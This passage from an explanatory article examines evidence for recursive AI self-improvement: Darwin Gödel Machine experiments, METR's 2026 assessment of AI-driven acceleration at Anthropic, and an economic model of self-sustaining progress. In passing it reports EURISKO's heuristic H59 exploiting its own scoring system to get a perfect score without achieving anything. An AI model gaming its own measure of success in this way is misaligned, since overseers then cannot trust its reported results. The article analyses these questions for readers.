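Another limit is that the score has a maximum. An agent that solves half the tasks can at most double its score. Once it solves them all, further progress would need harder tasks, which somebody or something would have to choose.

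### Removing one part at a time

To test whether self-modification mattered, Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the first agent making every change to the later ones. The later agents could still get better at programming, but that skill was never used to modify agents. Scores rose in the early rounds but soon levelled off, and the full system did better on both sets of tasks.

This is the best evidence in the experiment for real recursion, since the only difference was that the full system's improvers could themselves improve. But it doesn't show how long such improvement lasts. The first agent was deliberately basic, with a clumsy editing tool. Replacing that tool would make all later changes easier, which could explain much of the difference in results even if the improver hardly got better afterwards. An optimising compiler gets a similar, mostly one-time gain from compiling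 itself.

In a second comparison, the system had no archive and always modified its latest working agent. This version also did worse, because one bad change made it harder for the agent to produce good ones. With the archive, the system could return to an older agent and try something else, or keep modifying an agent that had scored lower than its parent. Two such agents were among the ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent.

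Because of the archive, 80 rounds also produced far fewer than 80 generations. Many of the agents were siblings or cousins, and the SWE-bench run made two at a time, which limited any line of descent to about 40 generations.

Zhang and colleagues prevented the agents from changing the procedure that managed the archive and chose the parents. They did this from the start, whereas Lenat protected part of EURISKO only after H59 had exploited his scoring system. They also ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits and kept a record of every change. They warn that if a benchmark omits something people want from an agent, such as safety, self-modification could make the problem worse with each generation.

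### Later systems

The Darwin Gödel Machine is built on the assumption that an agent good at programming is also good at improving itself, which may not be true of every agent. Suppose one agent solves 40% of its tasks but none of its descendants do any better, while another solves 35% and has descendants that reach 50%. The second is the better parent, although its own score is lower. The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore judges an agent partly by its clade, the biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes this measure, "clade-level metaproductivity", as a way to approximate the original Gödel machine.

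According to the same survey, Gödel Agent modifies its own code while running, and Live-SWE-Agent builds new tools for itself during a software task. Live-SWE-Agent therefore does not need a long run of self-modification before it starts work.

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) explains that Hyperagents goes further by letting agents edit the procedure that produces the modifications. EURISKO failed at something very similar when it tried to edit its control loop. Hyperagents also produced gains in more than one domain, but improving at several tasks that each have a test is still far from the general capability the paperclip scenario requires.

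### Better agents or a better improver?

This research has grown quickly. Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, and 74% of them appeared in 2026. They divide the field into two kinds of self-improvement. In bounded self-refinement, a system improves against a fixed outside evaluator. In open-ended recursive self-improvement, the system also changes the standards or machinery by which it improves, without a fixed outside evaluator. Nearly all the papers study the bounded kind, usually with an automatic score and people who check the results.

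By this definition, the original Darwin Gödel Machine was bounded, because people had fixed its tasks and its procedure for choosing parents. EURISKO was closer to open-ended before Lenat protected part of its code. H59 is an example of what can go wrong, since a system that can alter its own standard of success can get a perfect score without achieving anything.

Chen and colleagues also find that self-improvement tends to be stronger when the evaluator is stronger. The strongest evaluators are formal checkers, such as those that verify mathematical proofs, and the weakest is a model's own assessment of its work. Without outside feedback, language models mostly fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes make their answers worse. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their survey is limited because the most advanced work takes place inside companies, and outsiders see only what those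 companies publish.

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, separate the thing that improves from whatever improves it. They describe one step of improvement as

*X*ₖ₊₁ = *I*ₖ(*X*ₖ; *Φ*ₖ)

Here *X*ₖ is the system after *k* steps, *Φ*ₖ is the feedback on how well it performs, and *I*ₖ is the improver, which uses that feedback to produce the next version. An improver that never changes can still produce better and better systems, as it did in AlphaGo Zero. Liu and colleagues therefore argue that to establish recursive self-improvement, researchers must show that *I* has improved as well as the agents.

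One way to test this would be to take the improvers from, say, rounds 1, 40 and 80 of a run and give each the same mediocre program and the same feedback. If the later improvers made the program much better than the earlier ones did, the improver would have improved. If those from rounds 40 and 80 did equally well, its progress would have stopped by round 40, even if the agents' scores had kept rising.

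The Darwin Gödel Machine did better than a version with a fixed improver, so it passed a partial version of this test. EURISKO's learned heuristics also made its later searches more productive, though with Lenat's help. So programs have improved their own improvers to some degree, but no published result from these systems shows an improver getting better over many generations, let alone by a larger amount each time.

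Researchers disagree about how soon that might change. Schlak (2026) reports in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* that no AI had yet made a complete, improved copy of itself. Jeff Clune, who helped create the Darwin Gödel Machine, put the chance of a self-improving AI at around 10% within two years and 50% within five. He co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up that raised more than $650 million to build one, so he has a financial interest in the answer. Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral dissertation on self-improving AI and was about to join OpenAI, was less sure that AI would ever improve itself without people. He told Schlak that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve, and that an AI unable to judge its own results might get stuck after the first round.

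## AI doing AI research at Anthropic in 2026

AI research is a single field, but it produces the systems that do a growing share of its work. A language model that gets better at AI research can help build a successor that is better still, whereas a stronger Go program cannot design its own successor. Good described this loop, in which skill at designing machines compounds.

An AI company can also change more of its system than the Darwin Gödel Machine, which could edit the scaffold around a language model but not the model itself. Anthropic trains its own models, so its staff and AI agents can work on the scaffold, the training method and the next model together. The improvements come from a combination of people, AI and computing power, and in 2026 Anthropic and an outside evaluator each tried to measure how much the AI contributes.

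### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI that can design and develop its own successor without people. "We are not there yet," the company wrote, adding that recursive self-improvement was not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions were prepared for.

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because counting lines measures quantity, not quality.

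Anthropic also gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing fixed checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. The speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so Anthropic warns against reading it as a speedup of real training. AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by only 1% when it worked on a kernel that engineers had already tuned.

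In a larger project, Claude agents investigated how well a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. Methods were scored on a scale from 0%, the weak model's own performance, to 100%, the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week. The agents reached 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

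Claude was weaker at choosing goals. To test its judgement, Anthropic took 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a detour, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. A Claude judge that could see how each session ended preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But Anthropic had picked these moments because the researcher's choice left room for improvement. In 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The judge may also share some blind spots with the Claude it is judging, much as KataGo shared blind spots with the copy of itself it played against in training.

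Coding has sped up enough that Anthropic's engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it, and they have more ideas than the company can pursue. Anthropic cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the overall speed of a process is limited by the parts that have not sped up. The same limit applied to Engelbart's tools and AlphaEvolve's kernel. Anthropic has responded by automating some of the review too. It estimates that an automatic Claude review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website.

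The company describes three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls, perhaps because good research judgement does not come from more data and computing power, or because chips and electricity run short. In the second, which Anthropic thinks its evidence points to, AI does most of the development work while people continue to set directions and judge results. In the third, AI systems build their own successors, and the supply of computing power largely determines the pace. Even then, Anthropic expects much of the outside world to change more slowly, since learning what a drug does over decades of use would still take decades, however intelligent the AI.

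### Choosing which experiments to run

Much depends on whether AI can acquire what researchers call taste, the ability to tell which experiments are worth running. Anthropic still counted this as a human advantage in June. Four months later, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested models' taste on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The models designed experiments and drew conclusions from the results, but the same coding agent ran the experiments for all of them, so a model couldn't do well just by being a faster programmer.

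Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 human experts. With an experiment budget of $1,000, it would thus achieve about as much as the best human would with $2,300. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

This weakens the argument that a shortage of computing power must hold AI researchers back, because better choices get more out of each experiment. It is also better evidence about taste than Anthropic's detours, since the models were compared with the experts' best work rather than their mistakes. But the researchers still supplied the eight tasks. Deciding which problem a company should spend the next year on is a different skill, and feedback on that decision takes much longer.

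### Does more code mean better AI?

Sceptics such as the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa and the artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio doubt that more code means more capable AI, or that there is a "self" that improves. Other researchers have tried to quantify the doubt about code.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked what eight times as much code would imply for a researcher's total output. Kwa's simplest model multiplies two inputs,

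*Y* = *q*ₙ^*β* × *q*ₒ^(1−*β*)

where *Y* is research output, *q*ₙ is the amount of code, *q*ₒ is the amount of everything else a researcher does, and *β* is the share of time that went on coding before AI. If coding took half the time and AI helps with nothing else, output rises by the square root of eight, or about 2.8 times.

That figure holds only if a line of code is worth as much as before. In an earlier METR experiment, developers wrote perhaps 1.83 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, although the estimate was very uncertain. Dividing by that factor leaves 4.4 times as much code and about 2.1 times as much research. Some of the new code is also barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool nobody would have written by hand, which draws the dependencies between a project's tasks.

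AI progress depends only partly on researchers' output. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, has suggested that the pace of research depends on labour raised to the power 0.55 and compute raised to the power 0.45.

| Quantity | Counting every line equally | If AI code is 1.83 times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Code per engineer | 8.0 | 4.4 |
| Output per researcher | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Pace of AI research, with no extra computing power | 1.8 | 1.5 |

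*How an eightfold rise in code shrinks on the way to faster research (multiples of the level before AI)*

The sceptics are right that the eightfold figure is weak evidence by itself, but a substantial speed-up remains after these deductions. Kwa's central estimate for researchers was about 2.5 times, though others at METR disagree with the model and its conclusion.

Employees' impressions are weaker evidence. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without any AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. The company expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a literal fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic would do just as well without AI if its staff did everything four times as fast, including meetings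 and thinking. The article calls this very unlikely. People can even get the direction of the effect wrong. In METR's experiment in early 2025, open-source developers believed that AI had sped them up by about 20% when it had slowed them down by about that much.

It is fair to object to the word "self" in "recursive self-improvement", since Claude helps a company build the next model rather than rewriting its own program. But the feedback requires only that each model speed up work on its successor, which can be tested by measurement whatever the process is called.

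### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), dated 5 November. METR's staff had access to the company from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's detailed summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks. The staff interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. They saw scores for unreleased models but did not try those models themselves.

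Most of the public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, so a year at the new rate would bring roughly as much progress as two years at the old one.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
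| Anthropic's models, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

*METR's estimates of the acceleration, as Bot Mutiny reports them*

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic may have understated how good its earlier models were, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or its models may be less finely tuned to benchmarks than those of other developers.

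Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. From the public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

METR's conclusion is about "well-specified" tasks, which have a clear goal and can be graded by a program or a language model. In the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) note METR's warning that "messy" tasks, which are harder to define, may not have sped up as much. Training favours tasks that are easy to grade, for the same reason that AlphaEvolve works on kernels and not on whole training recipes. A doubling on well-specified tasks does not imply that Claude is improving twice as fast at management, negotiation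 or long-term strategy. Scores on many of Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to the maximum, which makes further progress harder to measure.

The public cannot check much of the evidence, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. METR reports that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of progress in algorithms and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Halfway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

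METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the work. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

Even so, the assessment corrected the public record. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private report's data that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

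The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of progress plausibly due to AI as an early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed this threshold.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

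METR's rough guess is that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If the causes simply add up, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase from 1 to 1.9, so AI's help alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR thinks other factors probably mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025, but it believes AI is now the main cause, for reasons that have been redacted.

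A new method can speed up progress without any help from AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability. The apparent cause was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. But AI companies also use computing power to run experiments, most of which never become part of a finished model. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more computing power for experiments. Counting that increase separately cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

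Greenblatt's formula shows why the split matters. If research labour becomes four times as productive and computing power for experiments stays the same, research moves about 2.1 times as fast. If that computing power also quadruples, research moves four times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of that fourfold growth and computing power for 45%. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives 44%, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion.

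One could reply that AI still caused the whole increase, since it gave the company a reason to provide the extra computing power. As an account of why Anthropic sped up, that is reasonable. But a company has to buy chips, and AI cannot multiply them by writing better code. An acceleration that depends on ever more chips will slow down when the supply or the money does, so Tadepalli's objection bears directly on whether the process could keep speeding up by itself. (A 2026 economic model sets out the condition for that.)

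METR believes that AI cannot yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggest it soon might. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis too.

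### Cotra's extrapolation

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks it is the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. She argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two.

1. Models improve through better algorithms and through more computing power for training. If training power grows no faster than before, better algorithms must supply all the extra progress. Suppose they supplied half of the old pace, or 0.5 out of 1. To bring the total to 2, they must now supply 1.5, three times as much. Cotra's range is two to three times.
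2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, progress grows with the square root of labour. Labour must therefore rise by the square of two to three, or four to nine times.
3. Researchers use up the easier ideas first, and faster progress uses them up sooner. Keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour, so the speed-up today may need to be around ten times.

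Cotra compares this to every researcher living ten days for each day that passes outside. Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold gain from their internal models. But the result is very sensitive to the starting figure. If overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast, the first step gives 1.8 instead of 3, and the second a little over 3 instead of 9. More computing power for experiments would lower the requirement further.

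If the acceleration compounds, the article's "naive extrapolation" is superintelligence within a year. Better models would speed up research, which would produce better models sooner, as in Solomonoff's example of researchers who keep doubling the speed of their own computers.

The date depends heavily on how much progress it takes to double the pace of research again. Suppose research now runs at twice its old pace, and let an "old year" be the amount of progress it used to make in a year.

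| Progress needed for each doubling of the pace | Time the first three doublings take | All later doublings |
|---|---|---|
| One old year every time | 6, 3 and 1.5 months | Within 1 year of the start |
| Two old years every time | 12, 6 and 3 months | Within 2 years |
| Four old years every time | 24, 12 and 6 months | Within 4 years |
| One old year, then two, then four, and so on | 6, 6 and 6 months | One every 6 months, with no end date |

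*How the same starting pace can lead to different outcomes*

Growth in the first three rows becomes infinite mathematically, but the minimum length of a training run would prevent this in practice. Growth in the last row is still very fast, but there is no date at which it becomes infinite. METR has observed only one doubling, which probably began partly for reasons other than AI. This is too little evidence to tell the rows apart or to rule out the pace levelling off.

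Forecasters have nevertheless underestimated the pace so far. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. He also cites Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal data on automation to a different milestone from Cotra's. Todd's projection has Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year. Cotra's extrapolation is a serious possibility, but it depends on the next doubling coming as easily as the last.

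### Discoveries outside the AI companies

If AI is speeding up research in general, the effect should appear in other fields too. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) uses public records of discoveries to look for a change of pace. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

The clearest change is in computer security.

| Software | Flaws disclosed in all of 2025 | Flaws disclosed in part of 2026 |
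|---|---|---|
| cURL, a tool for transferring data | 9 | 36 by 24 June |
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 | 39 by 5 August |
| Firefox, a web browser | 210 | 342 by 4 August |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August |

*Security flaws disclosed, as METR reports*

AI accounts for much of the increase in flaws found in OpenSSL and cURL, but it is rarely officially credited with finding flaws in Microsoft's products. Many of the newly found flaws are minor. One security company counted 45% more known flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more flaws that attackers had used. However, attacks often come long after a flaw becomes public.

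METR found that progress in mathematics had probably accelerated too, but by less. Monthly combinatorics paper submissions roughly doubled between January and July, from 377 to 743, though more papers do not necessarily mean more discoveries. AI helped solve three problems from well-known lists, which METR called weak evidence of acceleration. METR's count stops in August, before the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November.

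Optimisation is the closest of these fields to AI research itself. METR followed seven measures of how efficiently algorithms do a fixed job and, surprisingly, none showed a clear acceleration. The chess program Stockfish had gained about 50 Elo points a year since 2013, with no sign of speeding up. In a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible on fixed hardware, AI had made five of the improvements, which accounted for a fairly small part of the total progress. METR wrote this before October and November, when the AI-generated proofs that Maier describes settled one of the seven measures, the exponent for matrix multiplication.

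METR called the lack of acceleration in optimisation "somewhat of a puzzle" and listed several possible explanations. People may have spent far more on finding security flaws. Language models may be better suited to some problems than others, or the records may be too poor to reveal a change. AI companies may also be finding better algorithms and keeping them private, in which case the public record would miss the discoveries that speed up AI research. Anthropic redacted METR's estimates of these private discoveries.

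## The 2026 economic model of AI improving AI

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) derives the condition under which the pace of AI research would keep rising by itself, and roughly estimates how close AI development has come to meeting it. A single doubling of the pace is not enough to tell whether it will keep rising. Cunningham works at METR, which published its assessment of Anthropic seven weeks after the paper appeared.

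Because writers use "recursive self-improvement" in so many ways, Cunningham and colleagues ask instead about self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up without any additional researchers, chips or other outside input. This requires less than an intelligence explosion, which they define as AI capabilities reaching infinity in a finite time. Automating all AI research would not guarantee self-sustaining acceleration, because progress could still slow down if each discovery took much more work than the last. Cunningham and colleagues say that diminishing returns or a bottleneck could also prevent the explosion that Good wrote would "unquestionably" happen once machines could design better machines.

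### The elasticity condition

An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay the same. If a 1% increase in researchers leads to 0.6% more discoveries, the elasticity of discoveries with respect to researchers is 0.6.

The basic model uses three quantities.

- *A* is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a model of a given ability takes half as much computing power to train. Between 2019 and 2026, the computing power needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700.
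- *Ȧ* is the rate at which researchers add to *A*.
- *C* is the capability of the resulting AI.

Better algorithms affect the search for further improvements in two ways. They affect it directly, because earlier discoveries can suggest new ones or leave only the harder ones to find. They also affect it through AI capability, because better algorithms produce a more capable AI, which does more of the research. Writing *ε*(*Y*, *X*) for the elasticity of *Y* with respect to *X*, progress in algorithms accelerates by itself if

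*ε*(*Ȧ*, *A*) + *ε*(*Ȧ*, *C*) × *ε*(*C*, *A*) > 1

Suppose the direct effect is 0.5. Suppose also that 1% better algorithms make the AI 0.8% more capable, and that each 1% of capability brings 0.5% more improvements. The path through capability then contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the total is 0.9, just too low to meet the condition. If the AI became more useful in research, so that each 1% of capability brought 0.7% more improvements, the total would be 1.06 and the condition would hold.

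The threshold is one because growth is measured in proportion to *A*. When *A* has doubled, a 10% increase is twice as large as before, so researchers have to add improvements twice as fast to keep the same percentage growth. Growth slows if they add them more slowly than that and speeds up if they add them faster.

| Total elasticity | First doubling of *A* | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
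| 0.5 | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.5 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

*How long each doubling takes if the total elasticity stays constant*

With a total of 0.5, progress never stops, but each doubling takes longer than the last. At exactly one, growth is exponential, and any change in the total makes it slower or faster than exponential. At 1.5, the doublings would speed up so much that *A* would reach infinity after about three and a half years. Real elasticities do not stay constant, so no system would follow the last row for long.

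Economists have found a direct effect well below one in industries from farming to computer chips, and the same seems to be true of AI algorithms. A self-sustaining acceleration would therefore have to come mainly from the path through AI capability.

### Why the elasticities can fall

That path weakens if anything else needed for research becomes scarce. AI agents that can do most of the work may still have to wait for people to choose the problems. They may have more ideas than the company has computing power to test, or the model may need data that nobody has collected.

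*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes how two kinds of progress combine. Greater efficiency lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. Greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. In the long run, the weaker of these two effects limits how strongly research capacity responds to better technology. For example, a million AI researchers would add little if a tenth of every project still had to wait for human staff.

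Some algorithms also work well only in large training runs. In an extreme version that Cunningham and colleagues describe, capability equals training compute *T* multiplied by either *A* or *T*, whichever is smaller. If *T* is 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising *A* from 10 to 20 then adds nothing until the company buys more chips. They also suggest why this limit may not be permanent. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because growing computing power made those the useful ones to look for. An AI with a fixed supply of chips would have a reason to look for different ones.

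The analysis so far has held the supply of chips fixed. When Cunningham and colleagues relax that assumption, capable AI earns money, which pays for chips and data that make AI more capable. These economic loops can push the total past one when the research loop alone falls short. Tadepalli objects that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from extra computing power for experiments, but if AI's own earnings pay for the chips, the chips are part of the loop. However, investors still supply most of the money AI companies spend, and chips and data centres take far longer to build than a new algorithm takes to install. Local opposition can slow construction further, and has contributed to the cancellation of $85 billion worth of American data-centre projects in three years.

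### Narrow and broad acceleration

The loop depends only on the abilities that help with AI research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore divide capability into a narrow part, which speeds up the design of algorithms, and a broad part, which raises output in the wider economy. The broad part does not appear in the condition for accelerating algorithms. An AI could keep getting better at making training efficient without becoming much better at running a hospital or negotiating a contract.

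Broad capability accelerates only if it keeps benefiting from better algorithms. Suppose algorithmic efficiency grows by 10% one year, 20% the next and 40% the year after. If each 1% of efficiency adds 0.5% to broad capability in the first year, 0.25% in the second and 0.125% in the third, then broad capability grows by 5% every year, even though algorithmic progress is accelerating. The benefit from each 1% of efficiency is an elasticity. Cunningham and colleagues measure how it changes with a "superelasticity", the percentage change in the elasticity for each 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency. In this example the superelasticity is negative, because the benefit shrinks as algorithms improve.

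The benefit might shrink in this way because feedback is easy to get for some skills and hard to get for others. A computer can test a faster training routine in minutes, while learning whether a business strategy worked may take years. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, with rapid progress in software, games and mathematics and slower progress in messier fields.

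They also call the sharp division a simplification. An AI trying only to raise benchmark scores might discover how to learn new skills from very few examples, which would help with almost everything. The division still matters for the paperclip scenario, because the scenario's fourth premise requires gains in planning, persuasion and technology, and a narrow acceleration could be very fast without meeting that premise.

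### Growth spurts

Even within AI research, AI will probably help with some jobs much more than others. The result could be a growth spurt, in which progress speeds up for a while and then stalls. Cunningham and colleagues explain this with two necessary processes whose costs add up. If each costs 1 unit, the total is 2. If AI can improve only the second process, making it ten times cheaper cuts the total to 1.1, and further improvements can't bring the total below 1.

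| Second process becomes | Total cost | Overall efficiency | Effect of a further 1% gain in the second process |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cheaper | 2 | 1 | 0.5% |
| 2 times cheaper | 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33% |
| 10 times cheaper | 1.1 | 1.82 | 0.09% |
| 100 times cheaper | 1.01 | 1.98 | 0.01% |

*Two processes that each cost 1 unit at first, when AI improves only one*

The elasticity in the last column falls almost to zero. A loop could therefore start well above the threshold and drop below it even if the AI's skill didn't decline, because the process the AI improves would no longer account for much of the cost. Progress would pick up again only if AI learned to improve the first process too.

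A spurt also ends when an algorithm nears its ceiling. A kernel that runs at 50% efficiency can at most double in speed. AlphaEvolve's kernel for training Gemini has such a limit, and it accounted for only about a twentieth of training time. Other algorithms have improved by factors of hundreds and may still have much room to improve.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where testing a change takes little compute, such as running a finished model more efficiently, and less where each test needs a large training run, such as choosing a new network design. They also cite a July 2026 METR experiment in which an AI agent tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agent found savings cheaply at first, but its progress almost stopped after it had spent a few thousand dollars. Human contributors cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% speedup, and their returns fell much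 more slowly.

The agent's results come from a single run. The experiment also predates the October tests in which Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than human experts, so a newer agent might stall later. Still, the pattern matches the prediction from the two-process example and is a reason not to extrapolate from an early burst of easy gains.

### How strong is the loop now?

To put numbers into their condition, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it as three factors multiplied together. The result has to exceed one.

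1. The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Research effort combines staff, computing power for experiments and the AI systems that do research. Both rates have been roughly a tripling every year, so this factor is about 1.
2. The next factor is how much research effort rises with each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale from Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks.
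3. The last is how many ECI points better algorithms add. The slope is about 6.5, which means that each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

Nobody has measured the second factor, so they calculate how large it would have to be to meet the condition, which is 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort per ECI point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research at least 15% more productive.

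For comparison, they consider the period from February 2025 to the release of Opus 4.8, when Claude's score rose by 16 points. AI added little or nothing to engineers' productivity at the start, and Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain. That is about 9% per point, since 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is about 4. The product of the three factors is then 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.59, which is well short of one.

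The fourfold figure is probably too high. If the true gain was twofold, the result is 4.4% per point. In a survey by METR (2026), participants estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew from earlier studies that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

But 9% is an average, and the effect of each point has been growing. Suppose the first eight points each raised productivity by 2%. Each of the last eight would then have raised it by almost 17% to produce the fourfold increase, and the latest models would already be past the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was probably too weak to sustain itself, but was getting stronger and might become self-sustaining in the near future.

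Their threshold is also uncertain because it depends on how fast algorithms improve, and researchers' estimates of that rate vary widely. The table varies only this rate and assumes that research effort triples every year.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (initial training, small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5 times (initial training, the largest models) | 0.83 | 18% |
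| 3 times (used in the paper) | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5 times (all stages of development) | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times (all stages, a 2026 estimate) | 2.1 | 7% |

*How the threshold changes with estimates of progress that Cunningham and colleagues list*

If the highest estimate is right, a gain of 9% per point already meets the threshold. Research effort may also have grown faster, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The calibration therefore helps organise the evidence, but it cannot establish whether AI development is above the threshold.

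### What METR's finding adds

METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before came too late to be included in this calculation. Few forecasters had expected such a large speed-up so soon. In an August 2025 pilot study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, AI experts gave a 20% chance that progress would triple in speed by 2029, and experienced forecasters gave an 8% chance.

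The pace of progress can double even if the loop is below the threshold, because people are still adding researchers and chips. Suppose each 1% of progress leads, through better AI, to a further 0.5%. That brings another 0.25%, and so on, for a total of 2%. As long as outside inputs keep growing at their old rate, progress settles at twice its former pace. With the paper's estimate of 0.59, the pace would eventually be about 2.4 times the old one. METR's figure is close to what this model gives for a loop that is strong but not self-sustaining.

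A new method can have a similar effect without a loop. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in scores and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. METR attributes most of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI, but outsiders cannot check the evidence.

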